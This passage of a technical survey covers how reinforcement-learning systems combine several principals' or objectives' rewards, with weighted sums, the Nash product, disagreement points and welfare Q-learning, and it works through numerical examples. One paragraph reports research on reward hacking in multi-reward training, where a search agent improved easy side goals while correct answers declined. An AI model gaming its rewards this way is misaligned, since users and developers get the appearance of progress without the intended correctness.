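Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small system of this kind and ran it on a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of all moves would slip. In a world without slipping, the system first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. By the formula, each success multiplies principal 1's weight relative to principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by about 6. In a slippery world, the first move slipped. Principal 1's weight fell permanently to zero because principal 1 had considered a slip impossible.

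Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point by running 100 simulations from each position. In the world without slipping, principal 2's expectations held up until the system changed course, then dropped sharply. They worry that a principal in this position may want to end the cooperation, even after welcoming the policy in advance.

None of this settles what the initial weights should be. The probabilities have no units, so the evidence changes the weights by the same factor whatever the scale of the utilities. But multiplying Bob's utilities by $k$ makes his influence $k$ times as large throughout. If the initial weights are equal, the robot still makes the bet over the cake when $k$ is between 2/9 and 4.5. When $k$ is between 4.5 and 18, the robot splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one, which leaves Alice with an expected utility of 18,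 less than she would get from always splitting. Above 18, Bob gets the cake whatever its colour. On the frozen lake, it would take ten or eleven more successful moves to offset a tenfold increase in principal 2's utilities.

Critch leaves the initial weights to negotiation and warns that Pareto optimality is not enough to guide it, since a policy that serves only player 1 is also Pareto optimal. An acceptable policy must also give each side at least what it could get without a deal. Both sides have reason to exaggerate that fallback, and they may misreport their beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem to matter more to them. So it seems principals should negotiate over policies rather than weights, because changing units leaves a policy the same, while "equal initial weights" could mean almost anything depending on the units.

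### Weighted sums in language-model training

In language-model training, the separate rewards usually stand for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety rather than people, but the arithmetic is the same. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround for training on several rewards and lists sensitivity to scale among its flaws.

Even when every reward is on a scale from 0 to 1, a reward that barely varies between the sampled outputs has little effect on which of them scores best. *ParetoSlider* (2026), a paper on diffusion models (used mainly to generate images), calculates this effect for training that adds up the rewards and then standardises the total, as the popular method GRPO does when it receives a weighted sum. The ratio of two rewards' influence equals the ratio of their weights times the ratio of their standard deviations.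 If the weights are equal and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.1, the first reward has three times the influence of the second.

*Swiss-Knife* (2026) measured such spreads in a system that steers a language model as it writes, without retraining it. The typical spread was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With each weight at one third, harmlessness should therefore have had 52.2% of the influence, helpfulness 39.0% and honesty 8.9%. Honesty did suffer most when the experimenters switched off the step that evens out the spreads. For honesty, the correlation between the requested weight and the result fell from an already weak 0.21 to −0.01, over 60 prompts and seven settings of the weights. But part of that fall occurred because switching off the step also put the weighted scores badly out of proportion to another term in the formula.

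Some failures of weighted sums have less to do with units, and better units alone would not fix them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained on a weighted sum of correctness and several side goals, such as low cost and grounding its answers in sources. The side goals improved and the training score looked good, but the share of exactly correct answers fell. The paper's explanation is that training improved whatever was easiest to improve. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same drift towards easier rewards even when each reward is meaningful in itself, and *GDPO* (2026) reports that raising the weight of a harder objective does not always help.

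Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, object to the shape of the sum. A response that is very helpful and dangerously harmful can get the same total as one that is acceptable on both counts. Their remedy borrows from economists' models of consumption, in which an extra loaf of bread matters enormously to someone who is starving and hardly at all to someone with plenty. They bend a reward $r$ around a threshold before adding it to the others. With the settings that worked best, the threshold is zero and the transformed reward is

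$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(1 + r) & \text{if } r > 0,\\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0. \end{cases}$$

They trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, applying the transformation only to harmlessness. A larger model then compared its responses with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties. The new model won 75% of the rest, which is about 34% of all comparisons, and lost about 11% of the total. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that were not ties. The baseline had learned some odd behaviors, such as adding a disclaimer that it was not a doctor when a user asked for ideas about what makes up a culture.

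Most of the formula's benefit seems to come from counting harmful responses double, not from the logarithm. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the double penalty below zero, the model became evasive and its win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%. When they removed the logarithm instead, harmlessness slipped to 65% and helpfulness rose to 60%, which is arguably just as good a result as the full formula's. Doubling the penalty partly changes the exchange rate between the two rewards. The baseline weighted them equally, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger weight on harmlessness would have done as well. They also acknowledge that they tested only one small model.

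The transformation does not remove the dependence on units. Multiplying the harmlessness reward by ten raises the transformed value of a score of 1 from 0.69 to 2.40 and lowers that of a score of −1 from −2 to −20. The helpfulness reward stays the same, so the balance between the two changes. Both the 1 inside the logarithm and the straight line below zero cause this dependence, since a sum of pure logarithms is scale-invariant.

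## The Nash product and the choice of a zero point

Adding up logarithms turns a change of unit into a constant. If principal 2's rewards all grow by a factor of $c$, then

$$\log V_1 + \log(c\,V_2) = \log V_1 + \log V_2 + \log c.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy has the highest total. A sum of logarithms ranks policies exactly as a product of returns does, and economists name this product after the mathematician John Nash. Its general form multiplies the principals' gains:

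$$(V_1 - d_1) \times \dots \times (V_n - d_n).$$

The rule measures gains from the disagreement point $(d_1, ..., d_n)$, usually the returns the principals would get without a joint policy. When every $d_i$ is zero, the product is called Nash social welfare. We can start with that version because its units cancel most simply.

In the three-action example, the product selected C both before and after principal 2's rewards grew tenfold. To see that C wins whatever the factor $k$, we only need to check the Pareto frontier. If the policy chooses A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, the product is

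$$(0.6 + 0.4p) \times 0.6k\,(1 - p) = k\,(0.36 - 0.12p - 0.24p^2),$$

which falls as $p$ rises. Mixtures of B and C work the same way. The weighted sum with equal weights selected C only when $k$ was between 2/3 and 1.5.

Moulin's shared radio example, from *Cardinal Welfarism*, shows the same cancellation with many people. A listener who gets utility $u$ from the one station they like contributes $\log u + \log(\text{airtime})$ to the total. The manager controls only the airtime, so $u$ doesn't affect which plan is best. The best plan gives each station a share of airtime equal to its share of the listeners, so a station that three listeners in ten like plays 30% of the time.

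### Weights that adjust to the units

If a small change of policy changes each principal's return by $\Delta V_i$, the logarithm of the product changes by approximately

$$\sum_i \frac{\Delta V_i}{V_i - d_i}.$$

Near any policy, the Nash product behaves like a weighted sum in which principal $i$'s weight is $1/(V_i - d_i)$, so a principal that has gained little has a large weight. If principal 2 starts counting in tenths of a point, its gain grows tenfold and its weight falls to a tenth. With fixed weights, someone had to make this correction by hand.

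At C, both weights are 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The weighted totals are 1.67 for A, 1.67 for B and 2 for C. When principal 2's rewards grow tenfold, its weight drops to 0.167 and all three totals stay the same. But the weights depend on the policy they are used to select, so nobody can write them down in advance.

The same calculation leads to a guarantee. Because the achievable returns form a convex set, the system can always mix a little of another policy into the selected one. If that raised the weighted total, it would also raise the product, so the selected policy would not have been the best. With every $d_i$ at zero, it follows that

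$$\sum_i \frac{V_i(\text{other policy})}{V_i(\text{selected policy})} \le n.$$

The percentage gains and losses from switching to any other policy add up to zero or less. If the policy changed from C to A, for example, principal 1 would get 67% more and principal 2 would get 100% less.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, derive this inequality for policies. If all returns are non-negative, no term in the sum can be greater than $n$. They conclude that maximizing the Nash product gives each principal at least $1/n$ of what it would get under the max-min policy. The inequality also holds for every other policy, including each principal's favourite, so each principal gets at least $1/n$ of the highest return available to it. With two principals that means at least half, and C gives each of them 60%. A weighted sum guarantees no such minimum. With equal weights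 and $k$ above 1.5, it selects B, and principal 1 gets nothing.

The floor cannot be any higher, because a station with only one fan among $n$ radio listeners gets exactly $1/n$ of the airtime. Mandal and Gan construct a more extreme case with two principals, in which one action gives them 0.0001 and 1, and another gives each of them 0.01. Maximizing the product gives the two actions equal probability. Compared with always taking the second action, this roughly halves principal 1's return, from 0.01 to 0.00505, and raises principal 2's from 0.01 to 0.505.

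(When the $d_i$ are not zero, the floor applies to gains. Each principal gets at least $1/n$ of its largest gain among the policies that leave nobody below the disagreement point.)

### Nash's bargaining argument

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should each expect from a negotiation. In his example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money, and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the things in it.

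| Good | Owner before | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack | Owner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | Jack |

The last column shows the deal that maximises the product. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 12 × 5 = 60. If Jack also gave up the hat, the product would be 14 × 3 = 42, and if Bill also gave up the box, it would be 8 × 6 = 48.

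The ball goes to Jack even though Bill assigns it a higher number, because Bill's numbers are weighted by 1/12 and Jack's by 1/5. The ball therefore counts for 0.17 in Bill's hands and 0.20 in Jack's. If Jack multiplied all his numbers by ten, his weight would fall to 1/50 and every item would go to the same person as before. Under a plain sum, the same change would make Bill give up all five of his goods and get at most the pen in return.

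Nash did not start from the product. He set both people's utilities to zero for the case of no cooperation and noted that each utility function could still be multiplied by any positive number. Then he imposed three conditions on the solution:

- No other available bargain is better for both people.
- If a bargain is the solution for a large set of possibilities and is still available in a smaller set, it is the solution there too. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
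- If the set of possible utilities is symmetric between the two people, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.

Maximizing the product is the only rule that meets these conditions, and the barter example shows why. Dividing Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5 turns the deal in the table into (1, 1). In these units, no bargain has gains that add up to more than 2. (Including the box, for instance, gives 0.67 + 1.2 = 1.87.) A larger, symmetric set can therefore contain all the actual bargains and still have no total above 2. By symmetry and the first condition, its solution is (1, 1). That bargain is also in the smaller, actual set, so by independence it is the solution there too. Converting back to the original units gives gains of 12 for Bill and 5 for Jack.

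The proof uses scale invariance to divide by 12 and 5. Nash did not list it among his assumptions because his definition of a utility function already included it. But the three listed conditions are not enough to rule out max-min, which satisfies them apart from some ties and fails only scale invariance.

Economists have objected more to independence. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, explains that removing options can change the balance of bargaining power, but the condition does not let the solution change in response. Someone who has just lost their best alternatives may have to settle for less, even if the old bargain is still available.

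### From bargains to policies

A society comparing policies may have no negotiation whose failure could set the zero point, so it needs another one. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) assumed a special alternative, the origin, which they described as one of the worst states for everyone. From this assumption, they derived the Nash product as a measure of social welfare.

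Mandal and Gan adapted their approach to reinforcement learning. They consider a measure $W$ that gives every policy a score, depending on all the principals' rewards, and require four things of it:

- Pareto optimality: if one policy is better than another for some principal and at least as good for all the others, it scores higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: how two policies compare depends only on the ratios $V_i(\pi_1)/V_i(\pi_2)$, one for each principal. If another pair of policies has the same ratios, possibly under different rewards, $W$ ranks that pair the same way.
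- Anonymity: exchanging the principals' reward functions leaves every score unchanged.
- Continuity: if one policy's score lies between those of two others, some mixture of the other two policies' occupancy measures has exactly that score.

Their Theorem 5 states that if every state has at least four actions, any measure that meets all four requirements is an increasing function of the product of returns, so it ranks policies exactly as the product does. The construction in the proof uses strictly positive returns.

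The second requirement implies scale invariance. If principal 2's rewards are multiplied by $c$, the ratio becomes $cV_2(\pi_1)/cV_2(\pi_2)$, and $c$ cancels. Since no ratio changes, the ranking of policies cannot change. The counterexample for max-min is a rescaling in which max-min reverses its ranking of two policies when one principal's rewards grow fourfold.

The theorem is therefore not independent evidence for scale invariance, and anyone who doubts that property will reject the second requirement. It does show that if only ratios matter, the product is the only rule that meets the other three requirements.

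Ratios also depend on where zero is set. Returns of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 2, but if we add 1 to both, the ratio falls to 1.5. Mandal and Gan assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the returns from being negative but gives no reason why 0 should mean the same for every principal.

### What happens when the zero moves

Suppose principal 2's returns all rise by 1 in the three-action example, while $d$ stays fixed at (0, 0). The actions now give (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0.6, 1.6). If the policy chooses A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, the product is

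$$(0.6 + 0.4p)\,(1.6 - 0.6p).$$

Its derivative, $0.28 - 0.48p$, is zero at $p = 7/12$, so the rule chooses A about 58% of the time and C about 42%. Principal 1's return rises from 0.6 to 0.83. Without the added constant, principal 2's return falls from 0.6 to 0.25; with the constant, it is 1.25.

Nobody's preferences have changed, but principal 2 now appears to have at least 1 whatever happens, so a loss of 0.35 looks like a modest percentage. The guarantee from the first-order condition still holds, since 1.25 is more than half of principal 2's highest return of 2, but it means little because principal 2 gets only 0.25 of a possible 1 on the original scale.

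Moulin gives the example of choosing a site for a public facility on a straight street. Each resident wants it close by, so minus the distance is a natural utility. The product is then undefined, because the utilities are negative, and someone has to choose another zero. Suppose the street is 1 km long, with one resident at the left end and another in the middle. If a distance of 1 km counts as zero for both, maximising the product puts the facility 250 metres from each of them. But the resident in the middle can never be more than 500 metres away. If zero is instead set at the greatest distance each resident could face, maximising the product puts the facility at the middle resident's home.

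The choice of zero point is an acute problem for learned rewards. Zhong and colleagues describe two parties with opposite favourites and a compromise. Each party's reward is 1 for its own favourite, 0.5 for the compromise and 0 for the other party's favourite, and the Nash product is highest for the compromise. Adding 1 to all of the second party's rewards changes the products to 1 for the first party's favourite, 0.75 for the compromise and 0 for the second party's favourite, so the second party gets its last choice. The Bradley-Terry model predicts the same comparisons in both cases, so no amount of comparison data could show which set of rewards is right.

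This also explains why researchers describe the product's invariance differently. Fan and colleagues call Nash welfare scale-invariant, and Alamdari and colleagues object that it is not affine-invariant. Both are right about a product of returns whose zero point is fixed at 0. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), however, lists the Nash rule as affine-invariant.

 The formula in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* is $[V_1(\pi) - d_1] \times [V_2(\pi) - d_2]$, where the disagreement point is part of the problem and changes along with the returns. If principal 2's returns become $cV_2 + b$, then $d_2$ becomes $cd_2 + b$, and the gain is

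$$(cV_2 + b) - (cd_2 + b) = c\,(V_2 - d_2).$$

The constant $b$ cancels out of the gain, and $c$ multiplies every policy's product equally. In the shifted example, $d$ moves to (0, 1), so principal 2's gain at C is 0.6 again, and the rule selects C.

A fixed number other than zero is the worst option because it also destroys scale invariance. With the original rewards and $d_2$ fixed at −1, the rule selects the same mixture as in the shift example, 58% A and 42% C. If principal 2's rewards are multiplied by ten and $d_2$ stays at −1, the rule selects C.

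The safe approach is to specify the disagreement point as a policy or an outcome, then calculate its returns in the rewards' units. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares two ways to define a bargaining problem. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's textbook uses the possible agreements, a disagreement outcome and two preference relations, so its definition contains no numbers to update when the units change. Garrido-Merchán works directly with a set of utilities and a point $d$, which must be updated along with them.

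### Which policy should count as zero

Affine invariance does not determine which outcome to use as the disagreement point $d$, and this choice matters about as much as the choice of weights in a sum. A developer can make the rule select any Pareto optimal policy by naming that policy as the disagreement point, since no other policy then benefits one principal without hurting another. The table shows the effect of several candidate disagreement points in the three-action example, considering only policies that leave neither principal below $d$.

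| Disagreement point | $d$ | Selected policy | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each principal's worst return | (0, 0) | C | (0.60, 0.60) |
| Random choice among A, B and C | (0.53, 0.53) | C | (0.60, 0.60) |
| The same, with a duplicate of B in the list | (0.40, 0.65) | 23% B, 77% C | (0.46, 0.69) |
| Existing policy that always plays B | (0, 1) | B | (0, 1) |
| Reference model: 50% A, 30% B, 20% C | (0.62, 0.42) | 17.5% A, 82.5% C | (0.67, 0.50) |
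| Conflict that gives A 20% and B 80% of the time | (0.20, 0.80) | 58% B, 42% C | (0.25, 0.83) |

Using the existing policy as the zero point has practical appeal because nobody loses from the change, so nobody has a reason to block it. It also protects whoever is already doing well. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a version from multi-task learning, where the tasks a network is learning are treated as players bargaining over each small update to its parameters. If they disagree, there is no update. But if the household's system always plays principal 2's favourite, principal 1 cannot gain anything through this kind of bargaining.

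A reference model, such as the language model from which training starts, works in much the same way. The closest example is *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats the groups affected by a predictor as bargainers and uses each group's results under a baseline predictor as the disagreement point, though it then applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead of the product. For learned rewards, subtracting the reference model's average reward removes any arbitrary constant added to all the rewards. But the reference model may favour some principals because of what happened to be in its training data, and the rule then treats that advantage as an entitlement.

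A random policy depends on how the actions are listed, so it is not a neutral zero point. In the table, the duplicate of B could be a second programme that only principal 2 likes. It offers nothing that B does not, but adding it raises principal 2's return from 0.60 to 0.69 and lowers principal 1's from 0.60 to 0.46. With language models, a uniformly random policy would produce gibberish, which is probably close to every principal's worst outcome.

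Setting $d$ to each principal's worst return resembles Nakamura and Kaneko's choice of origin, except that the worst outcomes for different principals need not coincide. Alamdari and colleagues rescale each principal's returns so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Maximizing the product of the rescaled returns selects the same policy as using the worst returns as $d$, because dividing by each principal's range does not change which policy maximizes the product. With this $d$, the gains are never negative, and nobody has to imagine what would happen if cooperation broke down.

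However, the zero now depends on options that nobody would choose. Adding an action D with returns of (0, −1) lowers principal 2's worst return to −1, and the rule then selects 58% A and 42% C, as in the shift example. Principal 2's return falls from 0.6 to 0.25, even though the rule never selects D. The rule therefore favours principals whose worst case is mild, and it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though the product satisfies that condition when $d$ is fixed.

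Using the outcome of conflict as the zero point is closest to Nash's original idea. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) computes this outcome for a model with several loss functions. A competitive phase finds an equilibrium, a point where no player can do better by changing only its own part, and the losses there become the disagreement levels. A cooperative phase then starts from the same point and looks for improvements on every loss. This choice of zero point is sensible for predicting an agreement among parties who really could walk away. It is harder to defend as a standard of fairness, because a principal who can win a fight, or make one damaging for the others, gets more from the agreement.

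All of these candidates reward a high fallback, which gives principals a reason to exaggerate theirs. Moulin states that a principal always benefits from raising its own zero under the product. For example, suppose $d_1$ is 0 and principal 2 claims it can get 0.5 without a deal when it can really get 0. The rule moves from C to a mix of 37.5% B and 62.5% C, and principal 2's return rises from 0.6 to 0.75. A claim of 0.9 would raise it to 0.95 and leave principal 1 with 0.075. So the product stops principals from gaining by inflating their units, but whoever runs the system still has to check their fallbacks. Measuring the returns of a named policy is safer than asking principals for a number, although a principal can still misreport how much it likes that policy compared with the others.

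### Zero and negative gains

Nash considered only situations in which both people could gain. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) requires only that some option give every party at least its disagreement utility. Either condition can fail when a developer chooses the disagreement utilities $d$.

Suppose each principal in the three-action example could get 0.7 elsewhere. No policy gives both that much. C leaves each 0.1 short, and a fair coin toss between A and B leaves each 0.2 short. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so C scores 0.01 and the coin toss scores 0.04. A program that maximised the bare product would select the coin toss, although both principals prefer C. The logarithm avoids this mistake because it is undefined for negative gains, and *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD* uses it only where every gain is positive.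 No policy in this example meets that condition, so the rule selects nothing, and someone has to lower $d$, leave a principal out or give up on a joint policy.

Zero gains cause a different problem. If a third principal gets the same return from every policy, and $d_3$ equals that return, every product is zero and all policies tie. Alamdari and colleagues remove principals who are indifferent between all policies, which is harmless because those principals have nothing at stake. The problem is harder when a principal has preferences but cannot gain without pushing someone else below the disagreement point. One repair is to find the largest group of principals who can all gain together and maximise the product of their gains, while keeping everyone else at or above $d$. If several groups are equally large, the rule must also choose between them, and comparing their products would make that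 choice depend on the units of each principal's reward.

The product can also give odd results when one gain is very small. Ng (1981) questioned it in *Bentham or Nash?* because a barely noticeable improvement for someone at a very low level of welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, doubling principal 2's gain from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the product even if principal 1's gain falls from 1 to just over 0.5. On scales from 0 to 1, that means giving up almost a 50% chance of principal 1's favourite outcome for an extra 0.1% chance of principal 2's.

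A defender of the product can reply that calling one change minute and the other enormous is itself an interpersonal comparison. That reply is fair but incomplete, because the example also depends on where the zero is. If $d_2$ were lower by 0.1, principal 2's gain would rise from 0.101 to 0.102, and the rule would give up only about 1% of principal 1's gain in exchange.

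## Computing and learning a policy that maximises the Nash product

Once someone has chosen a zero point, a system still has to find the policy with the highest product. For simplicity, let every $d_i$ be zero. The return $V_i$ is what principal $i$ can expect on average. What the principal actually receives in one episode, a single run of the task from start to finish, is a random total $G_i$, and $V_i$ is the average of $G_i$. So there are two different things to maximise:

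$$V_1 \times \dots \times V_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(G_1 \times \dots \times G_n)^{1/n}\right].$$

The first multiplies the averages. The second takes the geometric mean of the totals in each episode, then averages over episodes.

Fan and colleagues give an example in which the product of expected returns and the expected geometric mean rank two policies in opposite order. The first policy gives two principals either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability. The second always gives each of them slightly less than 0.5, such as 0.49. The first policy's expected returns are (0.5, 0.5), so it has the higher product, 0.25 against about 0.24. But one of the principals gets nothing in each episode, so its expected geometric mean is 0, against 0.49 for the second policy.

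Both objectives are scale-invariant. The earlier argument for the product also applies to the second objective. Multiplying principal 2's rewards by $c$ multiplies the geometric mean by $c^{1/n}$ in every episode, so it multiplies the average by the same factor.

The average geometric mean rewards fairness within each run, while the product of returns rewards fairness in the total over many runs. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the first when a single run matters most, and the second when the policy runs many times and the rewards accumulate. The product suits residents who watch television together every evening, because they can take turns choosing the programme. Heirs divide an estate only once, so the average geometric mean suits them better.

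Fan and colleagues chose the second objective because they did not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. However, the rule can reject a policy that both principals prefer in advance, since each would rather have an expected 0.5 than 0.49. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment. A small example supports this objection. Suppose one policy alternates between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and another always gives (0.9, 0.32). The second has the higher geometric mean in each episode, 0.54 against 0.52, so the rule selects it and principal 2 gets less than principal 1 every time, even though the two could have taken turns.

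### The product of returns is a convex problem

If the transition probabilities are known, the first objective is fairly easy. Mandal and Gan write it in terms of the occupancy measure:

$$\max_{d} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,R_i(s,a)\Big),$$

where $d$ must satisfy the linear constraints that make it a possible table of frequencies. (For a task with $H$ steps they use a separate table for each step.) Each inner sum is linear in $d$, the logarithm of a linear function is concave, and so is a sum of such logarithms. The objective is therefore a single hill over a region without dents, and a solver that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

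With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the program has 1,000 unknowns, while the number of deterministic policies is $5^{200}$. Each additional principal adds only one logarithm to the objective. The resulting policy may have to randomise, but it needs only the current state and the step number as input.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) illustrates such a solution with a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A and has time for three moves. Travelling to neighbourhood B takes one move, so the taxi can complete three rides in A, two in B, or one in each. The product of expected returns is highest if the taxi tosses a fair coin to decide whether to serve only A or only B, which gives an expected 1.5 rides in A and 1 in B. The average geometric mean of the returns is highest if the taxi always completes one ride in each neighbourhood.

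### Why the policy must remember past rewards

Standard reinforcement-learning methods rely on the Bellman recursion, in which the value of a state is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the next state's value. This works because rewards already received add the same amount to every option, so the system can ignore them. The recursion fails for a geometric mean because rewards already received can change which option is best.

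Peng and colleagues describe a choice between an option that gives two principals future rewards of (1, 1) and one that gives them (10, 0). If only future rewards count, the first option is better, because its geometric mean is 1 and the second's is 0. But if the principals have already received (0, 10), the total rewards are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with geometric means of 3.3 and 10, so the second option is better.

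Fan and colleagues show that the loss from forgetting can be as large as we like. Chance first gives a reward of 1 to one of $n$ principals. The system then arrives in the same state whoever was lucky, and chooses one principal to leave out while giving 1 to everyone else. A policy that remembers who was lucky leaves out that principal, and everyone finishes with 1. A policy that sees only the current state guesses right with probability $1/n$, and otherwise somebody finishes with nothing. With ten principals, the average geometric mean is 0.1 instead of 1. (The product of returns needs no memory here, because leaving out a principal at random gives everyone an expected total of 1.)

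Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that a system whose choices depend on past rewards has to keep measuring them after it stops learning, whereas an ordinary trained system no longer needs them. The household's residents would therefore have to keep using their dials.

A learned model that predicts rewards is an imperfect substitute for observing them. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the first action gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the system can then give 4 to either principal. If the system observes the first reward, it can give 4 to the principal who received nothing, and both finish with 4. A reward model would predict the average, (2, 2), in either case, so the system would choose wrongly half the time and the average geometric mean would be 2. A safe alternative that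 always gives (3, 3) would then be better. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise developers who expect to lose access to the rewards to train the policy on the reward model's output from the start.

Peng and colleagues repair the recursion by adding the rewards received so far, $G$, and the number of steps left, $t$, to the description of the state. Without discounting, their version is

$$V(s, G, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\, G + R(s,a),\, t-1\big),$$

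and when no steps are left, the value is the geometric mean of $G$, or whatever other welfare function the developer chose. Their algorithm, RAVI, rounds $G$ down to a grid so that the table stays finite. With 100 steps and a grid spacing of 1, each state needs about $100^2$ = 10,000 entries per time step for two principals, and $100^5$, or ten billion, for five.

Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the geometric mean is APX-hard, even in a deterministic environment. They turn the problem of dividing indivisible goods into a decision process in which each state is an item, each action gives the item to one person, and a deterministic policy is a complete division. Earlier work had shown that, for some constant factor, it is NP-hard to find a division whose geometric mean is within that factor of the best. So unless P = NP, no efficient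 algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every case.

This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' result, because their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states and actions only if the number of principals is fixed and the welfare function is smooth. Maximising the product of returns avoids the difficulty because a policy can give an heir a 50% chance of inheriting the house.

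### Welfare Q-learning

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the system has to learn by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. In Fan and colleagues' version, Welfare Q-learning, each entry is a list with one number per principal. At each step of an episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It usually picks the action with the highest geometric mean of the rewards received so far plus the discounted estimate $Q(s,a)$. Occasionally it picks a random action to explore.
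2. It observes the rewards $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. In $s'$, it finds the action $a^*$ whose estimated future rewards have the highest geometric mean, this time ignoring the past.
4. It moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*)$.
5. It adds the discounted new rewards to the running totals.

The method is a heuristic because step 1 uses memory but step 3 does not. Suppose the principals have received (0, 10), and the system can go either to a fork that offers (1, 1) or (10, 0), or to a place that gives (2, 2). If we ignore discounting, the table values the fork at (1, 1), so the system compares totals of (1, 11) and (2, 12). It therefore avoids the fork, where it could have finished with (10, 10). Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the table is not guaranteed to be optimal.

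The paper's proof that the algorithm always converges has a gap. It assumes that any small change in the table shrinks after an update. But if two actions have estimates of (4, 1) and (1, 4), their geometric means are equal, so a tiny change can switch $a^*$ from one to the other, which changes each principal's estimate for $a^*$ by 3.

Fan and colleagues tested the method in two simulated grid worlds, averaging over 50 runs. In one, a taxi serves several pairs of origins and destinations, one for each principal. In the other, the system gathers gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest average geometric mean in both, ahead of a weighted sum whose weights they had tuned for this measure, a policy that alternates between the principals' individually best policies, and a version that used the same table without memory. The alternating policy came close in the taxi world,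 after a search had set it to switch every 227 steps. Learning slowed as the number of principals grew.

They also tested scale invariance by changing the value of a sword. When every item was worth 10, the agent maximising the weighted sum neglected swords. When a sword was worth 50, that agent collected swords and neglected gems. The agent using Welfare Q-learning collected roughly the same mix of items both times.

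Peng and colleagues later reused Fan and colleagues' taxi world, with 100 steps per episode and ten random starts. The table gives the average geometric mean.

| Principals | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Alternating (learned) | Alternating (computed) | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 5.14 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 0 |
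| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Welfare Q-learning has no clear advantage over simple alternation with two or three principals, and its scores vary a lot between runs, but with five it is the only learned method that serves every principal. RAVI does better throughout, but its task is easier because it is given the transition probabilities in advance, as is the computed version of alternation.

Nash welfare can also help a developer choose among systems trained for other objectives. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), several agents harvest apples in a game called Clean Up. In new runs, the method the researchers had selected for its total harvest produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The method they had selected for its Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples and a Nash welfare of 270, so the harvest was almost as large and much more evenly divided.

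### What it costs to learn

Mandal and Gan study how much a system loses while it learns to maximise the product of returns. Their algorithm is optimistic. Before each episode, it considers all transition probabilities that are still consistent with the data, finds the combination of probabilities and policy with the highest product, and follows that policy. Regret is the gap between the best policy's product and the product of the policy actually used, added up over $T$ episodes. With $n$ principals, $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, they obtain these bounds, leaving out constants and, in the upper bounds, logarithmic factors:

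| Objective | Regret is at most about | Some problem forces at least about |
|---|---|---|
| Product of returns | $n H^{n+1} S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n\,(H/2)^n \sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Lowest return (max-min) | $H^2 S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |

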